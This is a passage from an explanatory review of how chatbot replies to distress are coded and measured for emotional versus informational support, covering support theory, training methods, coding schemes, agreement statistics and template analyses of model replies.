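# Why general-purpose chatbots answer distress with advice and information, and how the balance with emotional support is measured

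## Emotional support, informational support and how chatbots are trained

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer almost any request, and many people also tell them about grief, quarrels and bad days at work. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of US adults, and more than one in eight adolescents and young adults, turn to such systems for mental health support. A common complaint is that the replies consist of suggestions and facts when the person may have wanted to feel understood. Psychologists and communication researchers were studying the same complaint about spouses, friends and strangers decades before chatbots existed, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from their work.

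### One message and three replies

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "They passed me over for promotion again and gave it to someone I trained. Six years here and I feel worthless."

A reply could offer only validation, telling the person that the feeling is understandable: "I'm sorry. After six years, and with the job going to someone you trained, it makes sense that you feel crushed." It could offer only advice: "Ask your manager this week what the decision was based on. Bring a list of your main results, and update your CV in case the answer doesn't satisfy you." Or it could combine them: "I'm sorry, it makes sense that this hurts after six years. When you're ready, ask your manager what the decision was based on, and bring a list of your main results."

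The apology and the validation are emotional support, which means acknowledging a person's feelings, showing understanding of them or offering comfort. The meeting, the list and the CV are informational support, which covers advice, facts, explanations, referrals and other help with the problem itself. None of the three replies addresses the word "worthless". A sentence such as "You trained someone well enough to win that job" would do so by offering esteem support, which affirms a person's worth, ability or point of view.

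Endorsement and reframing are easy to confuse with validation. "Your boss obviously plays favourites" is endorsement, because it agrees with the user about who is to blame when the chatbot has heard only one side. "Promotions often depend on budgets and timing" is reframing, because it offers another way to interpret the situation. Chi and colleagues had two language models label nine such behaviours in 8,930 replies from GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. Validation and esteem support tended to rise and fall together, as part of a soothing cluster. Agreement with the user's explanation of events or verdict on other people belonged to a separate cluster. The two clusters had almost no correlation (0.04), so a reply can be warm about the user's hurt without taking a position on the boss.

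Researchers disagree on whether validation counts as emotional support. Burleson (2003), in *The experience and effects of emotional support*, treats esteem support as a form of emotional support. The Social Support Behavior Code, which many later studies use, separates the two and classifies agreement with a person's perspective as esteem support. A reply that opens with "your reaction makes sense" can therefore score as emotional support in one study and esteem support in another.

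### Optimal matching theory

In *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support*, Goldsmith (2010) recounts that studies of what helpers said and did seldom found convincing or consistent evidence that kind words and practical help protect people against stress, even though they would be expected to. One explanation was that early tests grouped together people with very different troubles, such as bereavement and unemployment, and ignored whether the help suited the trouble.

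The psychologist Carolyn Cutrona proposed the optimal matching model in 1990 and developed it further with Daniel Russell that year. According to the model, the type of support that best prevents harm to physical or mental health depends on the kind of stressful event. *Communicating Social Support in Computer-mediated Contexts* (Rains, Peterson and Wright, 2015) describes the model in full. It includes five types of support. Informational support and tangible support (money or physical help) are "action-facilitating" because they help a person do something about the stressor. Emotional, esteem and network support (connecting a person with others) are "nurturant" because they help a person bear the emotional consequences. Stressful events differ in whether they involve a loss, whether the person can control them, which part of life they affect and how long their consequences last.

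Cutrona and Russell focused mainly on how much control a person has over the event. They expected action-facilitating support to be more useful when the person can still prevent the event or limit the damage, and comfort to help more when nothing can change it.

The promotion example shows how hard this rule is to apply. The person can't change the decision, which calls for comfort, but has some control over the next round of promotions, which calls for advice. Both descriptions are accurate, so the right response under the model depends on which one the helper takes to be the problem. A helper might understandably try to offer both comfort and advice.

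Rains and colleagues checked whether helpers behave as the model would suggest. They pooled 41 analyses of online messages between people coping with illness, and sorted the illnesses by how much a patient can do beyond taking medication. Informational support made up 48.6% of the messages about more controllable conditions and 48.0% of those about less controllable ones, a difference that chance could explain. Other features of the illness mattered more. The informational share was 55.6% for long-lasting conditions and 41.9% for shorter ones, and the emotional share was 45.6% where the risk of death was higher and 37.4% where it was lower. This is weak evidence against the theory, which concerns what works, not what people offer. The sorting was also coarse, because every message about diabetes counted as a message about a controllable problem, even if the person had already done all they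 could. Still, the volunteers in these forums evidently did not choose between comfort and advice based on how much the patient could control.

### Burleson's account of comforting messages

Matching theory concerns which type of support to give, while Brant Burleson, a communication scholar at Purdue University, studied what makes comforting messages good or bad. He ranked messages by how "person-centred" they are, meaning how far they openly acknowledge the other person's feelings, spell them out, treat them as legitimate and place them in context.

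He gives the lowest rank to messages that deny or criticise the feeling, or that tell the person how to act and feel. "It's only a job, so stop dwelling on it" would be one. Messages in the middle recognise the feeling only implicitly, by offering sympathy, a distraction or an explanation meant to make things look less bad. Highly person-centred messages, at the top, help the person put the feeling into words and explore the reasons for it. In the promotion case, a friend might say, "You taught this person the job and then watched them get it. Is it losing the role that hurts most, or what you think it says about you?"

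Burleson and his colleagues asked people to rank or rate such messages, sometimes as single lines and sometimes within written conversations. They judged highly person-centred messages to be better across a range of situations. Women favoured them slightly more than men did in one early study, but a later one found no difference between the sexes. These judgements show how sensitive or effective a message seems, but not whether it makes anyone feel better. *How does the comforting process work?* gives more direct evidence of that. In that experiment, 258 people talked about something that had upset them with a conversation partner trained to be more or less person-centred and more or less warm in manner. The person-centred, warm style went with greater emotional improvement, and person-centred comfort also encouraged people to put their thoughts into words.

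A stock line such as "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" reaches only the middle of Burleson's ranking, because it expresses sympathy without mentioning this person's six years or the colleague they trained. A reply can therefore contain emotional support, and a study can count it as such, even if it falls well short of what Burleson's participants rated highest.

Burleson's review also treats advice as potentially helpful. It cites work by Anita Barbee and Michael Cunningham, who divided helpers' behaviour into consoling, solving the problem, distracting from the feeling and dismissing the problem. Consoling helped most, solving also helped, and the other two did not. In another study he describes, married Americans and Chinese said how much they wanted each of five kinds of support from a spouse. Emotional support came first and informational support fourth, and the Chinese participants wanted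 more information than the Americans did. People may well rank these kinds of support differently when the helper is a chatbot, which has a great deal of information but no shared life with them to draw on.

### Venting and seeking advice

Chi and colleagues use a distinction from the psychological literature between two reasons for telling someone about a problem. Venting is open-ended talk about feelings, meant to bring release and acknowledgement from others. Advice-seeking is more controlled and future-oriented, and is meant to find a solution.

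To see whether people write differently when venting than when seeking advice, researchers collected 178,858 posts by 14,040 Reddit users who had posted in communities for both. They compared each user only with themselves, which removes differences in personal style. When venting, people used more all-or-nothing language (a difference of 0.66 standard deviations) and more words of distress and negative emotion (0.56 to 0.82). When seeking advice, they wrote more tentatively (0.34) and used more words for thinking a matter through (0.32). These differences are clear across large groups of posts, but many individual posts could have come from either group.

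The promotion message is one of those. "Worthless" and "again" sound like venting, but the message also describes a practical problem with an obvious next step, and it contains no question. *When support is needed*, a study of a forum for people with alcohol problems, notes that questions make a need for information fairly plain, whereas a disclosure can hint at several needs, including advice and compassion. Human readers seem to lean towards emotional support when they have to guess. In 1,000 forum messages that crowd workers had coded for *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support* (2015), the more a person disclosed about bad feelings or bad events, the more emotional support the first reply contained. The link was modest, with standardised coefficients of about 0.25.

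People who know each other have more information than a chatbot does about what support the other person wants. Dunkel-Schetter, Folkman and Lazarus (1987) interviewed 150 middle-aged people once a month for six months, each time about a recent stressful situation, and recorded how they had coped and what support they had received. They concluded that the way a person copes gives others cues about what support is wanted. A chatbot with only two sentences of text misses much of that coping.

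Helpers misread the situation in ordinary conversation too. Jefferson and Lee (1981), in *The rejection of advice*, called the sharing of a problem a "troubles-telling" and contrasted it with a "service encounter", in which one person brings a problem and the other offers a solution. Giving advice during a troubles-telling turns it into a service encounter. Attention shifts from the person to the problem, and the teller becomes a recipient of advice. Tellers routinely resist this change.

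Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*, examine this in a telephone call between two friends. Katharine has scored very badly on the law school entrance test. Jenny asks how another friend did, then whether Katharine will sit the test again. Katharine says no, and adds that she had been hysterical but has stopped crying. Jenny asks why she doesn't try taking it again. Katharine replies that she doesn't know if she could put herself through it, and Jenny later suggests that she "just" study differently this time. Holmes and colleagues argue that the word "just" makes matters worse, because it presents the solution as easy and so implies that the person with the problem should have managed it alone. They studied a small collection of such cases and did not estimate how common the pattern is.

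In the call, Jenny mistakes an account of troubles for a request, though nothing suggests that she is indifferent. This mistake is harder for a chatbot to avoid because most of the messages people send it are requests.

### Three meanings of "gap"

Writers who describe a gap between chatbots' informational and emotional support can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

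The gap may lie within a reply: it contains more informational than emotional content. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, fed Reddit posts piece by piece to two small open models and labelled each response. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, advice appeared in 58.9% of responses and empathy in 32.1%, which looks like a wide gap. But validation appeared in 55.7%, and their scheme files it under esteem support. Anyone who counts validation as emotional support will find that the gap nearly closes. (The labelling model also found validation more often than the human annotators did, so the 55.7% is probably too high.)

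A second kind of gap is the difference between chatbots and human supporters, which depends heavily on which humans are compared. Star and colleagues cite an assessment by Chiu and colleagues (2024) in which language models acting as therapists resembled low-quality human therapy because they offered so much problem-solving advice when clients shared emotions. In the health forums that Rains and colleagues reviewed, however, informational and emotional messages were the two most common types, with no significant difference between them. A reply that is half advice would therefore seem ordinary in such a forum, even though it would seem heavy-handed from a therapist.

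The remaining gap, which communication researchers call a "support gap," is between the support a person wanted and what they received. *The Effect of Under- and Over-Benefited Support Gaps on Hurt Feelings* distinguishes people who receive less support than they desire from people who receive more. This gap can't be measured from the reply alone, because it depends on what the person wanted. If the writer of the promotion message wanted a plan for Monday morning, the advice-only reply leaves no support gap, even though the gap between advice and emotional support within that reply is as wide as possible. The purely validating reply would give the writer less advice than they wanted.

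### How an assistant is made

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers build these models in stages.

In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge amount of text, including web pages, books, forums and code, and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The resulting model can imitate a consoling friend, a careers columnist or a rude stranger, because the text includes writing by all of them. But it doesn't consistently reply to messages. Given the promotion message, it might add a third sentence of complaint instead of answering.

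Chatbots learn to answer requests through instruction tuning, in which developers continue the training on example requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. The model is still trained to predict text, but the text is now a helpful reply. How it learns to respond to distress at this stage depends on how many of the examples involve distress and on what their writers considered a good answer.

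Preference optimisation refines the instruction-tuned model. The model produces two or more answers to the same message, and raters (people or other models) pick the best one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned model. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

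If raters chose the combined reply over the purely validating one in 73% of comparisons, the combined reply would score about one point higher, and training would push the chatbot towards replies like it. Each comparison records only which reply the rater chose, not whether they chose it for the sympathy or for the plan for the meeting. The rater is also usually someone other than the person who lost the promotion.

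## How a reply is coded for the kinds of support it gives

Researchers code a reply by splitting it into units and giving each unit a label from a fixed list, called a coding scheme. They then count the labels and compare the counts to find out what the reply contains.

Two teams can code the same replies and report different gaps because they make different choices at each step. They may label whole replies, sentences or phrases, and allow one label per unit or several. Some report a kind of support's presence rate, which is the share of replies that contain it at least once. Others measure how much of each reply it fills, for example its sentence share. Teams also choose what to compare based on the kind of gap they want to measure.

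### The Social Support Behavior Code

Cutrona and Julie Suhr devised this scheme for conversations between spouses and published it in 1992. Suhr and colleagues described it in detail in 2004. Coders use it to record what supporters do, such as advising or sympathising, but not how well they do it.

Star and colleagues adapted the scheme for their tests of two small open models, using twelve labels in four groups. Emotional support consists of sympathy (sorrow about the person's situation), empathy (naming, showing an understanding of or gently asking about the person's feelings) and encouragement (hope and confidence about the future). Informational support consists of advice the person can act on alone, referral to outside help, teaching of facts or skills, and "situational appraisal", which invites the person to see the situation differently. Esteem support consists of compliments, validation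 and relief of blame. Network support consists of reminders that others share the experience and offers to be there for the person.

Situational appraisal, a form of reframing, counts as informational support, so a reply that offers a kinder way to look at the lost promotion is coded as informational. One of the codebook's examples begins "It's natural to feel stuck sometimes", which many readers would take as comfort.

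The validation label is also broad, covering both acceptance of a person's feelings and explicit agreement with their views or conduct. One example endorses someone's plan to take some distance from a partner: "you're doing the right thing!" However, a sentence telling someone that it is "completely understandable to feel apprehensive" appears under relief of blame. A high validation rate under this codebook can mean that a model often accepts people's feelings, often agrees with their decisions, or both.

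Star and colleagues labelled whole turns, giving each at most its three most prominent labels. If a long reply sympathises, validates, advises, explains and recommends a therapist, two of those five acts go unrecorded.

### Ten tactics for expressing empathy

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) wanted labels that a reader could locate in the wording of a reply. They began with behaviours from earlier research on empathy and social support. Three raters then revised the list while coding replies by people and by models, ending with ten "tactics". The examples below apply these tactics to the promotion message.

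| Tactic | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Gives the writer's own reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | Accepts or normalises the person's feelings | "Anyone would be hurt." |
| Paraphrasing | Restates or interprets what the person said | "You trained this person yourself." |
| Empowerment | Affirms strength, worth or ability | "You're good at this job." |
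| Reappraisal | Offers another way to see the situation | "One decision isn't a verdict on you." |
| Self-disclosure | Shares the writer's own experience | "It happened to me last year." |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | "Ask for feedback." |
| Information | Gives facts, explanations or resources | "Many firms publish their criteria." |
| Assistance | Offers the writer's own help | "I can read your CV." |
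| Questioning | Asks about feelings or circumstances | "What did your manager tell you?" |

The raters labeled each phrase with a single tactic, so one sentence could contain several. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. When the same tactic appeared several times in a row, the raters counted it once, because they found it hard to tell where one piece of advice ended and the next began.

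Gueorguieva and colleagues link the tactics to three facets of empathy: sharing another person's experience, taking their perspective and feeling concern for them. They place advice under concern and information under perspective-taking, so on this view a helper who gives advice is expressing empathy. They do not divide the tactics into emotional and informational ones, so anyone using these tactics to measure a gap between the two has to add that division afterwards.

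The two schemes also classify some common phrases differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues code "It wasn't your fault" as reappraisal, but in the codebook of Star and colleagues it fits relief of blame, a kind of esteem support. "You're not alone" is validation in the first scheme but fits network support in the second.

### The eight strategies of ESConv

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) released ESConv, a dataset of conversations between pairs of paid crowd workers who labeled their own messages. One worker in each pair described a problem from their own life, and the other acted as the supporter. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of dialogue systems for emotional support, covers eight studies that built on ESConv.

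The design follows the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, which has stages of exploration, insight and action. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's behaviour and feelings is difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. In their version, the supporter first explores the problem, then comforts the person through empathy and understanding, and finally helps them act on it. Supporters can change the order when a conversation calls for it.

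Before writing each message, the supporter chose one of eight strategies:

- **Question**: asking about the problem.
- **Restatement or paraphrasing**: putting the person's statements more concisely.
- **Reflection of feelings**: describing what the person feels.
- **Self-disclosure**: sharing a similar experience or emotion.
- **Affirmation and reassurance**: affirming the person's strengths and encouraging them.
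- **Providing suggestions**: proposing changes without telling the person what to do.
- **Information**: giving facts, opinions, resources or answers.
- **Others**: greetings and anything else.

Suggestions made up 15.6% of supporters' messages and information 6.1%, so informational support totaled 21.7%. Affirmation and reassurance (16.1%), self-disclosure (9.4%) and reflection of feelings (7.8%) totaled 33.3%. Questions were the most common strategy, at 20.9%.

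These shares describe the support people give after training more than the support they give spontaneously. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training, which presented the three stages and the eight strategies. Liu and colleagues then kept 1,053 of 2,472 conversations, requiring, among other things, that the help-seeker's distress had fallen. The average drop, from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, therefore partly reflects this selection. The dataset also reflects Liu and colleagues' view that comfort without any push towards action may do little for a person's emotions. Their supporters tended to ask questions early and make suggestions later.

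ESConv has no validation label. In one published example, the supporter labeled "I can see how that would make you frustrated" as restatement or paraphrasing, though reflection of feelings would have fit at least as well. The labels reflect what supporters thought they were doing, and an outside reader might describe the same replies differently.

### A worked calculation

The combined reply to the promotion message can illustrate the arithmetic: "I'm sorry, it makes sense that this hurts after six years. When you're ready, ask your manager what the decision was based on, and bring a list of your main results."

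The first sentence contains sympathy and validation, and the second contains advice. If validation counts as emotional support, the reply gives one sentence to each kind of support, so the informational share minus the emotional share is 50% − 50% = 0. But the advice takes up 20 of the 31 words, so counting words gives 65% informational and 35% emotional support, a gap of 29 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded shares.

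Now suppose the chatbot adds four more sentences.

| Sentence | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. "I'm sorry, it makes sense that this hurts after six years." | Sympathy, validation |
| 2. "When you're ready, ask your manager what the decision was based on, and bring a list of your main results." | Advice |
| 3. "It's understandable if you're angry as well." | Validation |
| 4. "Ask which skills they will look for next time." | Advice |
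| 5. "Many employers keep written promotion criteria, which HR can often share." | Information |
| 6. "If the answer is vague, update your CV and see what other firms offer." | Advice |

In a hundred replies built like this one, emotional and informational support would each have a presence rate of 100%, so the two would be balanced by that measure. Their shares of sentences would still be unequal, and would depend on which category validation is coded under.

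| Measure (invented example) | Validation as emotional support | Validation as esteem support |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional presence rate | 100% | 100% |
| Informational presence rate | 100% | 100% |
| Emotional sentence share | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Informational sentence share | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Informational minus emotional share | 33 points | 50 points |

In the right-hand column, the emotional presence rate is 100% only because the reply includes the words "I'm sorry". Without them, the rate falls to zero and the gap in sentence share grows to 67 points, although the reply still tells the person twice that their feelings make sense. Even with the apology, a coder limited to three labels per reply has to drop one of sympathy, validation, advice and teaching, and might well drop sympathy because it takes up only two words.

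Counting tactics can even reverse the result. Under the phrase rules of Gueorguieva and colleagues, the six sentences contain emotional expression, validation, paraphrasing, advice, validation, paraphrasing, advice, information and advice, in that order. If paraphrasing counts as emotional support because it shows understanding, five of the nine tactics are emotional and four are informational. The gap is now −11 points, in favour of emotional support. A short phrase of comfort counts as much as a long sentence of advice, and the two pieces of advice in the second sentence count as one.

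All of these results are calculated correctly. A presence rate can show whether a chatbot ever acknowledges feelings. The share of sentences or words given to suggestions is closer to what a person sees when they complain that a reply is mostly suggestions.

### Which strategy a model picks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, used the ESConv labels to measure which support strategy a model chooses before it writes a reply. They used the later release of the dataset, which has 1,300 conversations (*Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, 2022). They cut the conversations off partway and gave a model the dialogue so far, the help-seeker's description of the problem and definitions of the eight strategies. The model had to name a strategy and write a reply that followed it. They counted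 the strategy the human supporter had used at that point as the correct answer.

Their first score is proficiency, meaning how well the model picks the correct strategy. For each strategy i they calculated an F1 score, q_i. It combines precision (how many of the model's choices of i were correct) with recall (how many of the cases that called for i it found):

q_i = 2 × precision_i × recall_i / (precision_i + recall_i)

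Overall proficiency, Q, is the average of the eight F1 scores.

A model can have low proficiency because it guesses at random or because it keeps choosing the same strategy. To tell these apart, Kang and colleagues turned to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. Every strategy has a strength p, and the probability that strategy i beats strategy j is:

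P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If we write p_i as e^(s_i), this becomes 1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)), the formula developers use to fit a reward model to raters' choices.

A "contest" here is a point in a conversation where the human supporter used strategy j. If the model chooses i instead, i beats j, and w_ij counts how often this happens. Suppose a model offers reassurance 60 times where the human asked a question, and asks a question 3 times where the human offered reassurance. If these were the only two strategies, reassurance would be 60/3 = 20 times as strong as asking questions, and would win with probability 20/21, or about 95%.

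With eight strategies, no such shortcut exists. Kang and colleagues start with every strength at 1 and update all of them 20 times with this rule:

new p_i = (Σ_j w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j)) ÷ (Σ_j w_ji / (p_i + p_j))

The top line adds up the wins of strategy i, with more weight for wins over strong rivals, and the bottom line adds up its losses. They then scale the strengths to an average of 1, so that a value above 1 means the model favours that strategy. Preference bias, B, is the standard deviation of the eight strengths:

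B = √(Σ_i (p_i − 1)² / 8)

It is 0 when the model favours no strategy over another. If one strategy had all the strength, B would be about 2.65.

In a preliminary test on 4,833 samples, GPT-4 matched the human's choice 22.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random guessing. The models date from 2023, so the results are of historical interest.

| Share of choices | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA2-70B |
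|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |

All three models chose reassurance most often. GPT-4 picked suggestions or information in 23.5% of cases, compared with 28.0% for the human supporters, and it almost never asked a question. Preference bias was 1.38 for ChatGPT and 0.47 for LLaMA2-70B, and GPT-4's published strengths give a value of about 1.35. Kang and colleagues counted the strategies that models named, not the sentences they wrote. A model can name reassurance and still fill half the reply with tips, so these results don't necessarily contradict the complaint that chatbots give too much advice.

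They also argue that preference bias makes support worse, but their evidence is mixed. When a separately trained model chose the strategies for ChatGPT, bias fell to 0.36 and the share of replies that raters scored as failures dropped from 16.7% to 8.0%. But proficiency also rose, from 13.5 to 21.1, so either change could explain the improvement. When ChatGPT revised its own replies, bias rose to 1.53, yet raters preferred the revised replies to the originals by 50.5% to 24.5%. The strategy also made little difference to average satisfaction. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT's replies scored 4.06 with the human's strategy, 3.94 with none and 3.92 with a random one.

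*Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar bias in newer systems. The study tested dialogue planners, which choose a strategy for the language model to carry out. With plain prompting and no planner, bias on ESConv was 1.38 for GPT-4.1, 1.54 for LLaMA3-70B and 0.73 for Qwen-32B. Two planners, PPDPP and TRIP, learn by reinforcement learning from simulated conversations, and both raised the bias of all three models, to as much as 2.16. GDPZero and DPDP search possible continuations before they choose, and both lowered it. Lower bias did not always bring more variety. With GPT-4.1, GDPZero reduced bias from 1.38 to 1.20, but the entropy of its choices, a measure of variety, fell from 1.32 to 0.61.

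The planners' choices changed most when Huang and colleagues replaced the model that played the help-seeker. If a simulated person responds well to one kind of support, a planner learns to keep offering it, whether or not real people would respond the same way. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added four inappropriate strategies to the emotional-support options, including playing down the person's problem and telling them what to do. Over ten rounds of training, the planners they tested used these two strategies more and more. For the ordinary ESConv strategies, Huang and colleagues report only how strong the planners' preferences were, not how they divided between comfort and advice.

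### How far coders agree

Coding by hand is slow, and researchers were automating it well before chatbots could do it. *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support*, for example, used computer-aided coding to study emotional and informational support in an online health community. Liu and colleagues mention other early work, including a study that sorted Twitter replies to stressed users by kind of support. The older classifiers learned from labelled examples. Researchers now often give a large language model a codebook and have it label the replies. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Star and colleagues ran theirs three times on each reply and kept the labels that appeared in at least two runs.

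To check the results, they had two people code some of the same replies and calculated Cohen's kappa for each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Label | Group | Model and person 1 | Model and person 2 | Person 1 and person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Informational | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Teaching | Informational | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Situational appraisal | Informational | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
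| Empathy | Emotional | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Encouragement | Emotional | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Validation | Esteem | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Unlike advice, validation is hard to recognise. One person found it in 14.8% of replies, the other in 40.7% and the model in 54.2%. Two people with those rates would agree on about 57% of replies by chance, and these two agreed on about 63%, which gives a kappa of 0.16.

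This affects any gap that includes validation. If the advice rate is 59%, close to the one Star and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between advice and validation for the same replies is 44 points using the first person's validation rate, 18 using the second person's, and 5 using the model's.

Star and colleagues take the two people's low agreement as a sign that validation has unclear boundaries. That is probably part of the explanation, but training seems to matter too. While developing the codebook, three annotators met twice a week to compare their codes and revise the definitions, and they agreed more on validation (0.607) than on advice (0.495). Informational labels are not always more reliable, since coders agreed about as poorly on situational appraisal as on validation.

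Gueorguieva and colleagues report better agreement overall. Their three raters coded 787 sentences, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. They then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the human-coded replies. Its F1 score was 0.84 for advice but only 0.62 for information, 0.59 for validation, 0.57 for emotional expression and 0.45 for reappraisal.

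In both studies, the automated coder identified advice more reliably than validation. Averaging over thousands of replies removes random errors but not a consistent tendency to overcount validation, which Star and colleagues found in their judge. Comparing two chatbots with the same judge is safer, as long as the judge makes similar errors on both. The errors may differ if one chatbot writes "your feelings are valid" and the other writes "six years is a long time to wait for that".

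## What a single reply to distress contains

Gueorguieva and colleagues used their ten tactics to compare 3,265 replies from six language models with 1,290 from people. Every reply answered a Reddit post by someone looking for support, and nobody wrote back, so the results apply to single messages, not conversations.

In Study 1, three models each answered 101 posts about romance, family and friends, work or school, travel and mental health, and human raters labelled the replies. In Study 2, newer models from the same three families answered 1,000 posts from seven forums, including r/confessions and r/offmychest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the replies. GPT-4o answered only 962 of the 1,000 posts because a content filter blocked the rest. The table gives the share of replies that contained each tactic.

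| Model | Paraphrasing | Validation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (Study 1) | 100% | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (Study 1) | 100% | 96.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (Study 1) | 97.0% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o (Study 2) | 99.3% | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (Study 2) | 99.8% | 89.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 (Study 2) | 95.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% |

Nearly every reply in Study 1 restated the person's situation, validated their feelings and gave advice. Information was almost as common, appearing in 94.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies and 88.1% of Qwen2.5's. The share of replies containing emotional support was therefore close to the share containing informational support. Questions were rare, appearing in 10.9% of Llama 3.1's replies, 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 0.9% of Qwen2.5's.

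In Study 2 the models validated as often as before but advised much less. GPT-4o validated in 96.0% of its replies and advised in 55.2%, a difference of about 41 points. The models also gave information less often, in 58.1% of replies for GPT-4o, 48.0% for Qwen3 and 19.6% for Llama 3.3.

The drop in advice doesn't necessarily come from the newer models, because the posts and the labeller changed too. The change of labeller probably doesn't explain much of the drop, since Claude is fairly accurate at identifying advice. The change in posts might, because people who write in a forum for confessions often don't ask for anything, and a model could reasonably give them less advice. Running the old and new models on the same posts would show how much of the drop comes from the models.

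The prompt in Study 1 told each model that it was a peer supporter and asked for an "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words. Someone who types the promotion message into a chatbot without these instructions may get less validation than the table shows.

### The order of the parts

The models also tended to use these tactics in the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe that order with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. They turned each tactic into a letter, so that a reply became a short string, and looked for a pattern that fitted as many strings as possible. The first part of their template is:

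`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

X stands for an expression of the writer's own feeling, P for paraphrasing, V for validation, E for empowerment, A for advice and I for information. Square brackets mean "any of these", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "once or not at all". Read from left to right, the pattern describes a reply that may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry". The reply then paraphrases, validates or alternates between the two. It may add another expression of feeling or a word of encouragement, and then it gives advice, information or more paraphrasing, in any mixture.

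The combined reply to the promotion message fits this template exactly. "I'm sorry" is X, "it makes sense that" is V, "this hurts after six years" is P, and the rest is A. The advice-only reply doesn't fit, because it has no paraphrase or validation before the advice. A reply that began "The same thing happened to me" wouldn't fit either, because the template doesn't include self-disclosure.

Longer replies repeat the cycle. The full template adds a stretch of validation, feeling, empowerment or reappraisal (R), then more advice, information or paraphrasing, and then both stretches again:

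`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

A reply matches the template if it goes through all of these stages or if it ends exactly where one of the shorter versions ends. For matching replies, Gueorguieva and colleagues also calculated coverage, the share of a reply's tactics that the template accounts for. If the template fits the first eight tactics in a reply of ten, coverage is 80%.

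| Writer | Replies that match | Average coverage of those replies |
|---|---|---|
| People with a psychology background (Study 1) | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Study 1) | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (Study 1) | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (Study 1) | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters (Study 2) | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o (Study 2) | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (Study 2) | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 (Study 2) | 59.9% | 81.1% |

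The researchers built the template from the Study 1 replies, through a mix of reading and automated search, so it should fit those replies well. Study 2 is the fairer test, and there the template still matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies.

A match does not prove that a reply contains advice, however, because a paraphrase can fill the last slot of the first part. The purely validating reply to the promotion message matches from beginning to end: "I'm sorry" (X), the six years and the trainee (P), "it makes sense that" (V), "you feel crushed" (P). This happens in practice. The first part of the template matched 87.9% of Llama 3.3's replies, but only 54.6% of all its replies contained advice and 19.6% information. Even if no reply contained both, at least 13.7% matched but contained neither. The template is therefore strong evidence of how models begin a reply, but weaker evidence of what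 they do next.

Gueorguieva and colleagues print in full a GPT-4 Turbo reply to someone whose rage while playing a video game had led to self-harm. The reply says sorry, restates the problem, calls the person's passion for the game "understandable", expresses concern about the self-harm and credits them for recognising that things have got bad. It then lists six numbered strategies: time limits, breathing and meditation, exercise, kinder self-talk, confiding in someone and seeing a therapist. The template covers 80.8% of the reply, and the rest is a closing passage of reassurance with a little more advice.

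The reply runs to about 330 words, more than twice the limit in the prompt. It opens with a kind paragraph of roughly 60 words, and the numbered list of suggestions takes up about 190. The advice may be justified, because this person had mentioned self-harm and a reply that never raised professional help would be hard to defend. The same layout would seem much odder in reply to a post about a lost promotion.

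### Which people to compare with

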